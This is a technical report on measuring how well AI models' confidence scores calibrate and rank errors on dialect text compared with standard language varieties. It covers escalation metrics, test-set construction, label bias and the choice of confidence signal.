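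| | Accuracy 90% | Accuracy 75% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AURC, perfect ranking | 0.005 | 0.034 |
| AURC, random ranking | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| Excess-AURC, perfect ranking | 0 | 0 |
| Excess-AURC, random ranking | 0.095 | 0.216 |
| AUROC, random ranking | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In each of the first two rows, AURC is much higher at the lower accuracy, even though the ranking is equally good. Excess-AURC removes this effect of accuracy for a perfect ranking but not for a random one. Traub and colleagues also note that excess-AURC still depends on accuracy, although it was meant to remove that dependence. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) divides excess-AURC by the difference between the random and perfect AURC values, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random at any accuracy.

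*Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AURC of Jev, a commercial decision model, was 0.039 to 0.090 higher in regional languages of Indonesia than in Indonesian, and concludes that Jev's confidence ranks errors less well in those languages. But Jev was also less accurate in many of them, and a fall in accuracy from 90% to 75% would by itself raise AURC by 0.03 with a perfect ranking and by 0.15 with a random one. Fadli and colleagues say that accuracy accounts for part of the AURC difference between Jev and stronger models. Their conclusion about ranking may well be right, but AURC alone can't establish it. They released all the predictions, so anyone can test it by computing AUROC for each language.

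AURC also gives a lot of weight to a few very confident errors. Among 1,000 answers ranked by confidence, an error in the top-ranked answer adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error in the middle. In results from Grimbly, two models each answered 69% of a set of English questions correctly, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.77. Their excess-AURCs differed much more, at 0.06 and 0.15, probably because the second model made some errors with very high confidence. On a set of small photos, Traub and colleagues traced such errors to ambiguous images and wrong labels, so labelling mistakes like those in MultiNLI could also raise a dialect's AURC.

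Traub and colleagues propose an alternative, AUGRC. It averages the share of all requests that are both wrong and unreviewed, and it depends on accuracy and AUROC in a known way:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

With an AUROC of 0.8, AUGRC is 0.023 at 90% accuracy and 0.069 at 75%. One dialect's AUGRC can therefore be three times as high as another's even when confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones equally well in both, though the AUGRC formula shows how much of the increase comes from accuracy. Reporting AUROC alongside accuracy is the clearest way to test the claim about confidence.

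### Count errors, not requests

The capture rate is a share of the system's errors, so its precision depends on how many errors the sample contains. For a capture rate *c* and E errors, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*) / E). The table gives this margin for a capture rate of 76%, as in case A, and the number of requests needed to find E errors.

| Errors in the sample | Margin | Requests at 75% accuracy | Requests at 90% accuracy | Requests at 95% accuracy |
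| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | ±17 points | 100 | 250 | 500 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 250 | ±5 points | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 4,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The standard variety can be harder to measure because the system makes fewer errors there. On one set of science questions, Grimbly's models made so few errors in English that he could not use English for some of his comparisons. The margin of error is also larger for a difference between two rates than for either rate alone. In case A, the capture rate is 76% of 250 dialect errors and 70% of 100 standard errors. The margin on this 6-point difference is about 10 points, so a test of that size could not show which variety the rule protects better. It would easily detect the difference in case B, where the dialect's capture rate is 24%. A test needs about 350 errors in each variety to have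 an 80% chance of detecting a difference between capture rates of 70% and 60%.

Low coverage causes a similar problem for the residual error rate. Yao and colleagues' smaller run had 150 requests per language. In Javanese, gpt-6-luna handled about 36 of them without review and got about one wrong, or 3%, compared with 8.1% in the main test. In Swahili, it made no errors in about 43 unreviewed answers, but that result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

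In live use, reviewers already check the escalated answers, so a team can spend its whole labelling budget on a random sample of the answers the rule did not escalate.

### Resample source items with all their versions

Test sets for several languages often contain translations of the same sentences, and a sentence that is hard in one language tends to be hard in the others. A cluster bootstrap accounts for this by drawing source sentences at random with replacement, up to the size of the original set, and including every language version of each sentence drawn. The evaluator then recomputes the measure for each variety and the difference between varieties. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Fadli and colleagues used 2,000 repetitions, and Yao and colleagues used 10,000.

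Treating every row as independent can make a confidence interval far too narrow. Grimbly asked 500 four-option questions four times each in every language, changing the order of the options each time, which produced 2,000 rows per language. If a model's four answers always agreed, a bootstrap over rows would give an interval half as wide as it should be. When two varieties are compared on versions of the same sentences, ignoring the pairing can make the interval for their difference too wide, because difficulty that both versions share cancels out. If the dialect sample contains several messages from each writer, the evaluator should resample writers.

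Bootstrapping does not remove the bias in ECE. Resamples contain duplicates, which add more chance variation, so on a small sample the whole confidence interval can lie above the true value.

Even with good intervals, some groups will be too small to judge. Petersen and colleagues tested a model that predicts reoffending among young people in Catalonia, on about 930 cases, and considered only groups of at least 100. The intervals were so wide that the researchers could conclude almost nothing reliable about fairness. In a study of depression risk with groups of at least 2,000 people, they found clear differences in both calibration and AUROC.

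Comparing many varieties requires wider confidence intervals. If a team compares 50 languages with English one at a time at the 95% level, it should expect two or three false alarms even with no real differences. Yao and colleagues widened their intervals so that there was a 95% probability that all 50 would contain their true values. A team that chooses a few varieties before looking at the results needs less widening and can detect smaller gaps with the same data.

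## Building test data for dialects and finding the gap in accuracy

To test the accuracy claim, a team would ideally use pairs of requests that differ only in language variety, with the dialect version worded as a speaker would write it. Meeting both conditions is hard. Text written by speakers is authentic, but it usually also differs from the standard text in topic and difficulty. Translators can keep the content the same, though the wording loses some of its naturalness. Software can convert standard text by rule, which is practical for dozens of varieties but may produce sentences that nobody would write.

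### Text that speakers wrote

For *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote harmful requests to an AI system, along with harmless counterparts, in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects. The 24,051 requests cover seven categories of harm. The best classifier was MARBERTv2, a model pretrained on about a billion Arabic tweets and then fine-tuned on 70% of the new data. It separated harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy in Modern Standard Arabic, 96% to 99% in Egyptian, Palestinian, Syrian and Algerian Arabic, and 87% in Moroccan Arabic. Its error rate was therefore about six times as high in Moroccan Arabic as in Modern Standard Arabic.

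The collection has more examples in Moroccan Arabic than in Algerian or Palestinian, so a shortage of Moroccan examples can't explain the result. The researchers suspect that MARBERTv2's pretraining data included too little North African Arabic.

The test sets differ in content, which makes their error rates harder to compare. In the Algerian and Palestinian data, every harmless request is adult content and no harmful one is, so a model could separate the two by topic alone. The Moroccan task is harder because the harmless requests are about self-harm, harming others and harassment, like many of the harmful ones. The Modern Standard Arabic data has the same overlap, though a third of its requests are harmful adult content. Even if the model got all of those right, its error rate on the rest would be only about 3%, so content probably doesn't explain the whole Moroccan gap.

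The model also had to name the type of harm. For this task, the paper emphasises F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a category's items the model finds with the share of its assignments to that category that are correct. Average F1 across categories was 0.91 in Modern Standard Arabic, 0.80 in Algerian and 0.69 in Moroccan, but accuracy was 81% in both Algerian and Moroccan. The lower Moroccan F1 may come partly from how the score treats an empty category. The Moroccan data contain no adult content, so that category could score zero if the model put even one Moroccan request in it. Six categories averaging 0.80 and a seventh at zero would average 0.69.

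### Human translations of the same items

*Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (Elsafty, Deußer and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same items in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and in dialects to avoid differences in content. The table shows the results for version 1.14.0 of the decision model Jev. The last column is the dialect error rate divided by the MSA error rate.

| Dataset | Task | Dialects | MSA accuracy | Dialect accuracy | Gap in points (95% interval) | Error ratio |
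| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArBanking77 | Sorting bank customers' requests | 1 | 74.9% | 66.9% | −7.94 (−9.27 to −6.64) | 1.3 |
| Belebele | Reading comprehension | 5 | 95.6% | 89.9% | −5.69 (−6.81 to −4.57) | 2.3 |
| DialectalArabicMMLU | Knowledge questions | 5 | 84.8% | 81.1% | −3.63 (−4.31 to −2.95) | 1.2 |
| SIB-200 | Naming the topic of a sentence | 8 | 87.7% | 87.3% | −0.35 (−1.03 to +0.35) | 1.0 |

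The banking requests, in Palestinian Arabic, have the largest accuracy gap in percentage points. Proportionally, the error rate rises most in reading comprehension, where it more than doubles. An operator who planned review capacity from the MSA error rate would underestimate dialect errors by the largest factor on that task.

The gap also varies widely between dialects, which the averages don't show. On Belebele, it is 2.8 points for Egyptian Arabic and 8.6 for Mesopotamian Arabic. On the knowledge questions, it is 1.7 points for Saudi and 7.2 for Moroccan.

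The gap is close to zero on SIB-200, perhaps because a few content words that the varieties share are often enough to identify a topic. Elsafty and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. In 795 of the 8,032 pairs, the dialect version was identical to the MSA version, which could have masked a gap. When they excluded those pairs, the gap was still only 0.39 points.

A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better service for dialect speakers, so reports of a gap should include both accuracies. Between Jev 1.13.0 and 1.14.0, the gap on the knowledge questions shrank from 4.58 to 3.63 points because MSA accuracy fell by about a point while dialect accuracy stayed at 81.1%. Jais-2-8B, an Arabic language model, had a gap of 3.8 points on the banking requests, but it got only 20% right in MSA and 17% in Palestinian.

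Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny*, warn that translators' grammar and word choice can follow the source text, especially if it is MSA, and that the result may sound unnatural to native speakers. This would make the dialect version too similar to the standard one, and the measured gap too small. Translation mistakes that made a question harder to answer would make the gap too large.

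Rewording can also change a model's answers even when the variety stays the same. Elsafty and colleagues have planned a test that would separate the two effects but have not yet run it. The test would compare each of a set of tweets by Egyptian and Gulf speakers with a Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) version and with a paraphrase in the same dialect. If the paraphrase changes accuracy as much as the MSA version does, the variety is probably not the cause.

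*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) used a different control for African American English. It compared reasoning prompts that people had rewritten in the dialect with standard prompts containing increasing numbers of typos. Large models performed worse on the human rewrites than on even the standard prompts with the most typos, so unfamiliar spelling alone seems unlikely to explain the gap.

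### Rule-based conversion

Multi-VALUE is a software package that rewrites standard American English using 189 grammatical rules, based on a linguistic atlas of English varieties. For African American English, it changes "She is always studying" to "She always be studying" by dropping "is" and adding the habitual "be". The package applies each rule with a probability based on how common the feature is in the variety, but it makes uncommon features more frequent to stress-test models. Its rules cover grammar, so they miss most differences in vocabulary and how people phrase a request.

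*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used it to convert three question sets into six varieties of English. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, SciQ has science exam questions, and MMLU has questions on 57 subjects. The study left the answer options in standard English and tested Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini.

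The paper's main results cover only questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English. For African American and Singaporean English, it summarises the drops in accuracy as 5 to 16 points on BoolQ and 7 to 20 on MMLU, although its detailed results go up to 16.7 and 21.6. These figures overstate the accuracy gap, because accuracy on these questions starts at 100% and can only fall. Any rewording that changes some of the model's answers, even a paraphrase in standard English, will lower it.

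The next table shows how much difference this makes across all the converted questions for Singaporean English on MMLU. Its last two columns are estimates from the published percentages, in points of overall accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy in standard English | Accuracy in Singaporean English | Drop on questions first answered correctly | Right answers lost | Right answers gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
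| Gemma-2B | 34.1% | 34.1% | 21.6 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 58.5% | 10.1 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.5% | 68.7% | 11.2 | 8.0 | 5.2 |

Gemma-2B has the largest drop by the paper's main measure but no accuracy gap. It does little better than guessing among the four options per question, so converting the questions to dialect mostly changes which ones it happens to get right. The other two models lose only 2.8 points of accuracy.

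The largest overall gap in the study, 6.1 points for GPT-4o-mini on MMLU in Chicano English, is misleading for another reason. The rules changed only 6,772 questions for that variety, and the paper compares accuracy on them with accuracy on 11,672 questions in standard English. GPT-4o-mini kept 95.2% of its right answers after conversion and scored 65.4%, so it can't have scored more than 68.7% on the same questions in standard English, which makes the true gap at most 3.3 points. The next largest gap, 5.6 points for Mistral 7B on BoolQ in Singaporean English, is more reliable because it comes from nearly identical sets of questions.

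For MMLU questions converted to African American English, *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports average drops of 15.5% in social science and 18.2% in the humanities. Pan and colleagues found much smaller changes for the same variety, between −2.3 and +0.1 points over all MMLU subjects. Estimates this far apart must depend heavily on the models, the subjects or how the researchers produced the dialect text.

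A few grammatical features account for most of the losses that Pan and colleagues measured: existential "it" (as in "it's a problem" for "there's a problem"), the missing "is" or "are", and "y'all". In the American dialects they examined, each of these features alone produced 64% to 85% of the drop on questions where it applied. Dropping "the" rarely mattered. These percentages again cover only questions the model first answered correctly, so they include some random changes of answer.

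*DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) used Multi-VALUE on a larger scale, converting true and false claims and news texts from nine collections into 50 varieties of English to test 16 disinformation detectors. Ten of the detectors were trained for the task on standard English. On converted human-written texts, nine of these lost 1.4 to 3.6 points of F1 on a 100-point scale, while the tenth improved. On converted AI-written texts, detection was stable or slightly better. The other six detectors were language models given only an instruction, and they did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, fell by 20 points to 67.

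Most errors that conversion introduced were false alarms. The detectors marked 27,020 true texts as false and 4,169 false texts as true. About 80% of these errors had a confidence above 0.95, so an ordinary threshold would not have escalated them.

However, the quality of the converted text is in doubt. One of the paper's examples turns "Our democracy is" into "Our democracys are". The researchers used a language model to check the changes against the atlas. It matched only about 20% of the changes in human-written texts, and 10% in AI-written ones, to documented features of the intended variety. Errors by the language model may partly explain these low rates, since Multi-VALUE's developers report that native speakers accepted more than 95% of its conversions. Lucas and colleagues argue that detectors would do even worse on natural dialect, which has more kinds of variation. They could not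 test this because no collection of disinformation written natively in non-standard English exists.

### How far the results support the accuracy claim

The matched Arabic data are the best evidence for the accuracy claim, because people wrote both versions and the content is the same. They show a clear gap on three of four datasets for a 2026 model. The English results show a gap in the same direction once they include all the converted questions, but most of those gaps are only a few points.

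A small gap in accuracy can still mean many more errors for a dialect's speakers. On SciQ, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points in Singaporean English, from 97.7% to 96.1%, but its error rate rose by about 70%, from 2.3% to 3.9%. On SIB-200, by contrast, the error rate hardly rose. A team therefore can't assume that its own task has a higher error rate in a dialect, or estimate the gap from another task or a neighbouring dialect.

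### When the answer key is biased against the dialect

Toxicity labels record what annotators thought of a text, so they can depend on its language variety in a way that answers to exam questions usually don't. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on the data learned the association and were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that variety offensive. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

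Sabadin and colleagues describe a later study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, also from 2019, that found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five sets of labelled tweets. All the classifiers predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in African American English. In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

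Good calibration on a test set means little if the labels are biased. Suppose a model marks 100 dialect posts as toxic with a confidence of 0.9, and the annotators' labels agree on 90 of them. The model looks perfectly calibrated. But if the annotators misread 30 harmless posts among those 90, the model is right about only 60. If the system escalates only predictions with confidence below 0.8, all 40 false alarms pass without review, but the test counts only 10. A model that correctly called the 30 posts harmless would look worse, because the test would count those answers as errors.

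A model's confidence can also seem more or less justified depending on whose labels count as correct. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on two hate-speech datasets that record each annotator's label, gender and ethnicity. For each text, they calculated the Brier score against one annotator's label and subtracted the score against the majority label. Some models predicted the labels of minority annotators accurately but with low confidence. An escalation rule would then flag for review many answers that those annotators consider correct. The study compares groups of annotators, so it doesn't show what happens with text in a dialect.

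Matched test sets avoid part of the problem. If annotators label the standard version and the dialect version inherits the label, the dialect can't influence their judgement. This works only if the translation keeps the meaning. Test designers can also write pairs in which the same word is hateful in one sentence and harmless in the other. On HateCheck, a set of such tests, four models correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, according to Sabadin and colleagues. For text that dialect speakers wrote themselves, a team can ask speakers of that dialect to relabel a sample, starting with the apparent errors the model was most confident about, and then recompute the results.

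### When the variety label is uncertain

Comparing varieties also requires knowing which variety each text is in. Dialects overlap, and a short sentence often belongs to several. In one collection of translations, "Where is the station?" has the same wording in the Arabic of twelve countries.

Keleg and Magdy trained a model to assign tweets to the dialects of 18 countries, and it was only 51% accurate. They then asked speakers of seven dialects to check 490 tweets that the model seemed to have wrongly assigned to their dialect. The speakers accepted 325 (66%) as valid, so the model was right about those too. If texts that are valid in several dialects have only one official label, even a perfect model will score below 100%. For example, if 40% of sentences are valid in exactly two dialects and the dataset lists one at random, the best expected accuracy is 80%.

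Every common way of labelling varieties has a weakness. Labels based on location are wrong for an Egyptian living in Kuwait, and they count tweets in Modern Standard Arabic as dialect. Searching for typical dialect words misses dialect texts that don't contain them. Annotators tend to assign too many sentences to their own dialect. Keleg and Magdy recommend asking speakers of each dialect whether a sentence is valid in theirs, and allowing several labels per sentence.

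A sentence that is valid in both Syrian and Palestinian Arabic can reasonably count towards the results for both. Text in the standard variety is a bigger problem in a dialect sample, because it makes the accuracy gap look smaller. Suppose a system makes errors on 10% of standard requests and 25% of dialect requests. If 40% of the "dialect" sample is really in the standard variety, the measured dialect error rate is 19%, and the measured gap falls from 15 points to 9.

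Even a correct label doesn't show how much dialect a text contains. Dialect density measures this as the number of dialect features divided by the number of words. In *Automatic Dialect Density Estimation for African American English*, Johnson, Everson and colleagues (2022) studied it in recorded interviews with 65 speakers from five places in the United States. The average density ranged from 0.042 on the Lower East Side of Manhattan to 0.194 in Princeville, North Carolina. They also note that speakers may consciously use more or less dialect depending on the situation, so people may well use less when writing to a bank than when talking to friends.

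Most of these features were in pronunciation, which may not show in writing. Grammatical features made up only 0.4% to 2.9% of words. Even at 2.9%, at most about 29% of ten-word questions would contain one. Yet when Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to convert BoolQ into African American English, it changed 97% of the questions. The comparison is rough, because interviews differ from typed questions and people may respell words to match their speech. Still, it suggests that converted test sets contain far more dialect grammar than most real requests and may therefore overstate the average gap. A team can check this by measuring how often dialect features occur in a sample of its own requests and reporting accuracy separately for texts with few and many of them. Separate figures would also show whether the gap is large for the speakers who use the most dialect, which a modest average may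 hide.

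## Choosing a confidence signal, and how signals behave on unfamiliar text

How well an escalation rule catches a model's errors on dialect text depends partly on where the confidence score comes from. Four signals are common: the probability of the tokens in the answer, the confidence the model states in its response, agreement among repeated answers, and the probability a decision model returns.

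### How to obtain each signal

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the evaluator can rescale the probabilities of A, B, C and D to add up to 1. If C has a probability of 0.60 and the other three letters have 0.20 in total, the confidence in C is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. But rescaling can hide the fact that all four letters were unlikely. If C has only 0.03 and the other three letters have 0.02 in total, the confidence in C is still 0.60, even though 95% of the probability was on tokens that aren't valid answers.

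Evaluators often measure confidence in a free-text answer by averaging the probabilities of all its tokens. Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital with "It is Canberra", and the three words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30. The average is 0.76, although the only word that answers the question had 0.30. The average can also be too low for a correct answer, for example when the answer contains an unusual dialect spelling. Operators can get token probabilities from models they run themselves, but many commercial services don't provide them.

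Stated confidence requires only the model's text. The prompt asks for an answer and either a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure". A phrase must then be converted to a number, and the right conversion may differ between languages. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to estimate, from the wording alone, how confident an AI system was in its answer. Japanese speakers gave lower values to high-certainty phrases than speakers of the other six languages did. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain phrases higher values than the others did. A language model wrote the phrases separately for each language, so some of the difference may come from the phrases themselves.

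Stated percentages have other faults. In the same study, models tended to give multiples of five, which gives many answers the same score and leaves the operator few useful thresholds. Models also sometimes gave a confidence below 25% on questions with four options, where a random guess is right 25% of the time.

The evaluator measures agreement by asking the same question several times with some randomness in the model's output. If seven of ten answers are C, the confidence in C is 0.7. This also works without access to probabilities, but it requires generating ten answers instead of one. It fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. For example, a model that consistently misreads a dialect word could give the same wrong answer ten times and get a confidence of 1. With free text, the evaluator also has to decide which answers mean the same thing, and software may do this less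 well in a dialect.

A decision model returns a probability for each answer on the operator's list, so the operator needs only one run and no special access. If the probabilities must add up to 1 and the right answer isn't on the list, a wrong answer can get a high score. The developer may also release a new version whose scores behave differently, and the old threshold may not suit it.

### Which signal did best in recent tests

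Terranova and colleagues compared the first three signals in 23 open language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of the seven languages. Token probability had the best calibration and ranking overall. Agreement among ten answers was generally second, followed by phrases, and stated percentages had the worst calibration. Asking for a phrase also made token probability less reliable. Its average ECE was 0.11 when the prompt asked only for the answer and 0.28 when the prompt also asked for a phrase and gave examples.

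Across the signals, calibration was best in English. It was significantly better than in German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi, but not significantly better than in French. Differences in accuracy explained only part of this gap. The gaps between languages were narrower for token probability and agreement than for stated confidence. Ranking, measured by AUROC, was significantly better in English than in French, Italian, Japanese and Chinese, but not German or Hindi, although Hindi is probably the rarest of the seven in training data. All seven languages have a lot of training data compared with most African languages, so the study can't show which signal is best where data are scarce.

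Token probability lost its advantage when Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and let five models answer in free text. The ECE was 0.54 for average token probability and 0.49 for phrases. The AUROCs were 0.55 and 0.56, barely better than guessing, so neither signal would have been much use for escalation.

Xia and colleagues got better results with short factual answers in English. They tested ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 language models. On PopQA, one of their four question sets, a score that combined the token probabilities of the whole answer averaged an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for stated confidence. Their prompts told the models to give only the answer, which probably helped by excluding filler words. But the token-based score had an ECE of 0.39 on PopQA, so an operator would have to set the threshold using examples with known answers.

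The same study tested whether rewording the instruction changes confidence. The researchers phrased the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared the confidence scores for answers with the same meaning. On PopQA and a set of science questions, the typical variation was between 0.01 and 0.11, depending on the method. This would move some answers across a threshold, but most methods were fairly steady. However, the test did not reword the questions themselves, as a dialect would.

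A bigger weakness was that confidence often stayed the same when the meaning of the answer changed. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared the confidence of the most common answer with that of the rarest. The average difference, beyond the normal variation between equivalent answers, was between 0.00 and 0.25 on the two question sets, and at most 0.07 for stated confidence. Such a score may detect hard questions without detecting wrong answers. If a model mistakes a dialect question for an easy question in the standard variety, that mistake could produce a high score.

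### Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar text

A classifier learns boundaries between answers from its training data and applies them to every input, including inputs unlike any in that data. Confidence measures how far an input is from a boundary, and an unfamiliar input can be far from all of them. With two possible answers whose raw scores differ by *d*, the probability of the higher-scoring one is 1 / (1 + e^−*d*), so a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. The formula does not account for whether the model has seen similar inputs before. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) showed letters to models that could only recognise digits, and most of the methods they tested gave high confidence to the wrong answers that inevitably resulted.

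Models can also rely on surface cues. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) describes earlier work in which keyword-based predictions were overconfident on unfamiliar text with the same keywords. This could easily happen with a dialect. Suppose a customer uses a dialect verb form to say that they cancelled their card long ago. A model that recognises "cancel" and "card" but not the verb form might classify the message with high confidence as a request to cancel a card.

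The third cause is training that raises confidence more than accuracy. Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text and then tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. This instruction tuning can raise the model's confidence across all languages, including those in which it learns almost nothing new.

### Earlier tests of distribution shift

Ovadia and colleagues trained image classifiers on ordinary photos and tested them on photos distorted in 16 ways, each at five strengths. As distortion increased, accuracy fell and calibration got worse, whichever method they used to estimate confidence. Temperature scaling, fitted on ordinary photos, worked well under mild distortion but not strong distortion. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained models worked best, and five models gave most of the benefit.

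They also trained a text classifier that sorted online messages into ten topics with 95.5% accuracy, then gave it messages on ten other topics. Every answer it could give was now wrong, but only the averaged models consistently gave lower confidence scores than before.

*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) examined changes in text closer to ordinary language use. Models were trained on one dataset and tested on another with the same task. The table shows the results for RoBERTa, a text model from 2019, with ECE in percentage points.

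| Task | Training data | Unfamiliar test data | Accuracy, familiar → unfamiliar | ECE, familiar → unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | SNLI | MNLI, with several kinds of text | 91.2% → 78.8% | 1.9 → 3.6 |
| Whether two texts mean the same | Questions on Quora | Tweets | 91.1% → 86.7% | 2.3 → 9.6 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | SWAG | HellaSWAG, designed to mislead models | 82.5% → 41.7% | 1.8 → 11.9 |

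RoBERTa's confidence fell on unfamiliar text, but not far enough. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the ECE, so on the last task average confidence must have fallen by at least 27 points, from at least 80.7% to at most 53.6%, while accuracy fell by 41 points.

RoBERTa's accuracy fell less on tweets, by 4.4 points, but its ECE quadrupled. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a fixed number. The best number was 1.39 for Quora questions and 2.79 for tweets, so RoBERTa was much more overconfident on tweets. A correction fitted on Quora questions reduced the ECE on tweets only from 9.6 to 7.9. A team that had measured the small accuracy gap would not have expected calibration to be this much worse.

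Neither study reports how many errors a reviewer would have seen. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) came closer by testing a rule that let a model decline to answer. It mixed questions like those in the model's training data with questions from five other datasets, and required 80% accuracy on the questions the model answered. The model could answer 48% of the questions when its own probabilities were the confidence score, and 56% when a separate model predicted its errors. The separate model had learned from some unfamiliar questions, though not from the datasets in the test, so examples from one unfamiliar source can help with another.

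### Instruction tuning in 42 languages

More recent language models have seen text in many languages, but tuning can still disturb their confidence. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three models from 2023 and 2024 (Gemma2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) on three sets of instructions. They tested each model before and after tuning on GlobalMMLU, which has the same 14,000 four-option questions in 42 languages. They calculated confidence from the probability the model gave each option.

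The next table shows the results of tuning Gemma2-2B on the OpenHermes dataset. The last column is for tuning with label smoothing, the remedy being tested.

| Language | Accuracy, before → after tuning | ECE before tuning | ECE after tuning | ECE after tuning with smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 46.1% → 52.9% | 0.032 | 0.311 | 0.045 |
| Ukrainian | 33.1% → 38.8% | 0.051 | 0.395 | 0.042 |
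| Bengali | 30.1% → 33.2% | 0.069 | 0.373 | 0.046 |
| Yoruba | 27.6% → 29.6% | 0.068 | 0.240 | 0.065 |
| Amharic | 26.8% → 28.1% | 0.071 | 0.187 | 0.083 |
| Average of 42 languages | 32.6% → 37.2% | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |

In Yoruba and Amharic, tuning raised accuracy by two points or less but made the model far more overconfident. This supports the worry that confidence can rise without a matching gain in accuracy. But calibration worsened more in English, so the languages with the least data were not the worst affected.

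Among these five languages, calibration errors were largest in Ukrainian and Bengali, where accuracy was neither the highest nor the lowest. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was roughly its accuracy plus its ECE: about 0.84 in English, 0.78 in Ukrainian, 0.54 in Yoruba and 0.47 in Amharic. A threshold of 0.8 would then send most Amharic answers to a reviewer but probably let through many Ukrainian ones, even though 61% of them were wrong. The risk may therefore be greatest in languages where the model has intermediate accuracy but high confidence.

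The other two models changed much less. After tuning on OpenHermes, Llama's ECE rose from 0.020 to 0.074 in English but stayed at about 0.05 in Yoruba. Huang and colleagues conclude that tuning worsens calibration in all languages, but in their detailed results, Mistral's ECE fell slightly in Arabic, Bengali, Persian and Yoruba after tuning on OpenHermes. On MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages, Mistral's average ECE also fell, from 0.150 to about 0.13, after tuning on two of the three instruction sets.

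Label smoothing changes what the model learns to imitate. Ordinary training sets the target probability of the correct token at 1 and of every other token at 0, so it keeps pushing confidence up. With a smoothing rate β and K possible tokens, the target becomes

(1 − β) + β/K for the correct token, and β/K for each of the others.

With label smoothing at a rate of 0.1, the target for the correct token is just over 0.9, and training penalises probabilities above that. Huang and colleagues applied smoothing only to the instruction data and added no data in languages such as Yoruba. With smoothing, average expected calibration error (ECE) was lower for every combination of model, instruction set and test, and average accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

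Smoothing helped less in some settings and worsened calibration in others. With a different instruction set, Alpaca, it reduced Gemma's average ECE only from 0.242 to 0.170. For Mistral in Amharic, smoothing at a rate of 0.1 raised ECE from 0.144 to 0.204, and a rate of 0.2 raised it to 0.321. In earlier tests by Desai and Durrett, smoothing reduced RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.9 to 2.1 points but raised it from 1.8 to 8.8 on the familiar data. A developer who uses smoothing to help a dialect should therefore also check calibration on the standard variety.

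Huang and colleagues measured calibration but not ranking, so their results don't show whether tuning or smoothing changes the share of errors that a rule can catch. Terranova and colleagues measured both in seven languages. For token probability and agreement, instruction tuning generally made calibration worse but ranking better. An operator who chooses the threshold from examples with known answers might catch more errors with the tuned model, while one who treats a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of being correct might catch fewer. Tuning improved the calibration of stated confidence. Terranova and colleagues attribute this to tuned models being better at following instructions and answering in the required format.

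### How a dialect differs from the shifts tested

A dialect request is clear to people who speak the dialect, so any extra errors come from the system. Strong blur, by contrast, removes information from a photo, so people make more mistakes too. Wording a request in dialect also leaves the right answer unchanged, whereas in the test with new message topics, none of the available answers was right.

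The size of the shift is harder to judge. A dialect usually shares many words with the standard variety, and most language models have seen at least some of it. If that makes the shift mild, the results of Ovadia and colleagues suggest confidence might stay fairly well calibrated. But unlike blur, which affects the whole photo, a dialect may change only the word that decides the answer and leave the rest of the sentence familiar.

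Of the shifts described here, the move from Quora questions to tweets is probably the most like a change of dialect, because the task stays the same and the writing becomes less formal. Calibration got much worse with little loss of accuracy, which is a reason for concern. However, the tweet dataset counts two tweets as having the same meaning if they link to the same web page, so some of the labels must be wrong, which could make the model look more overconfident than it was.

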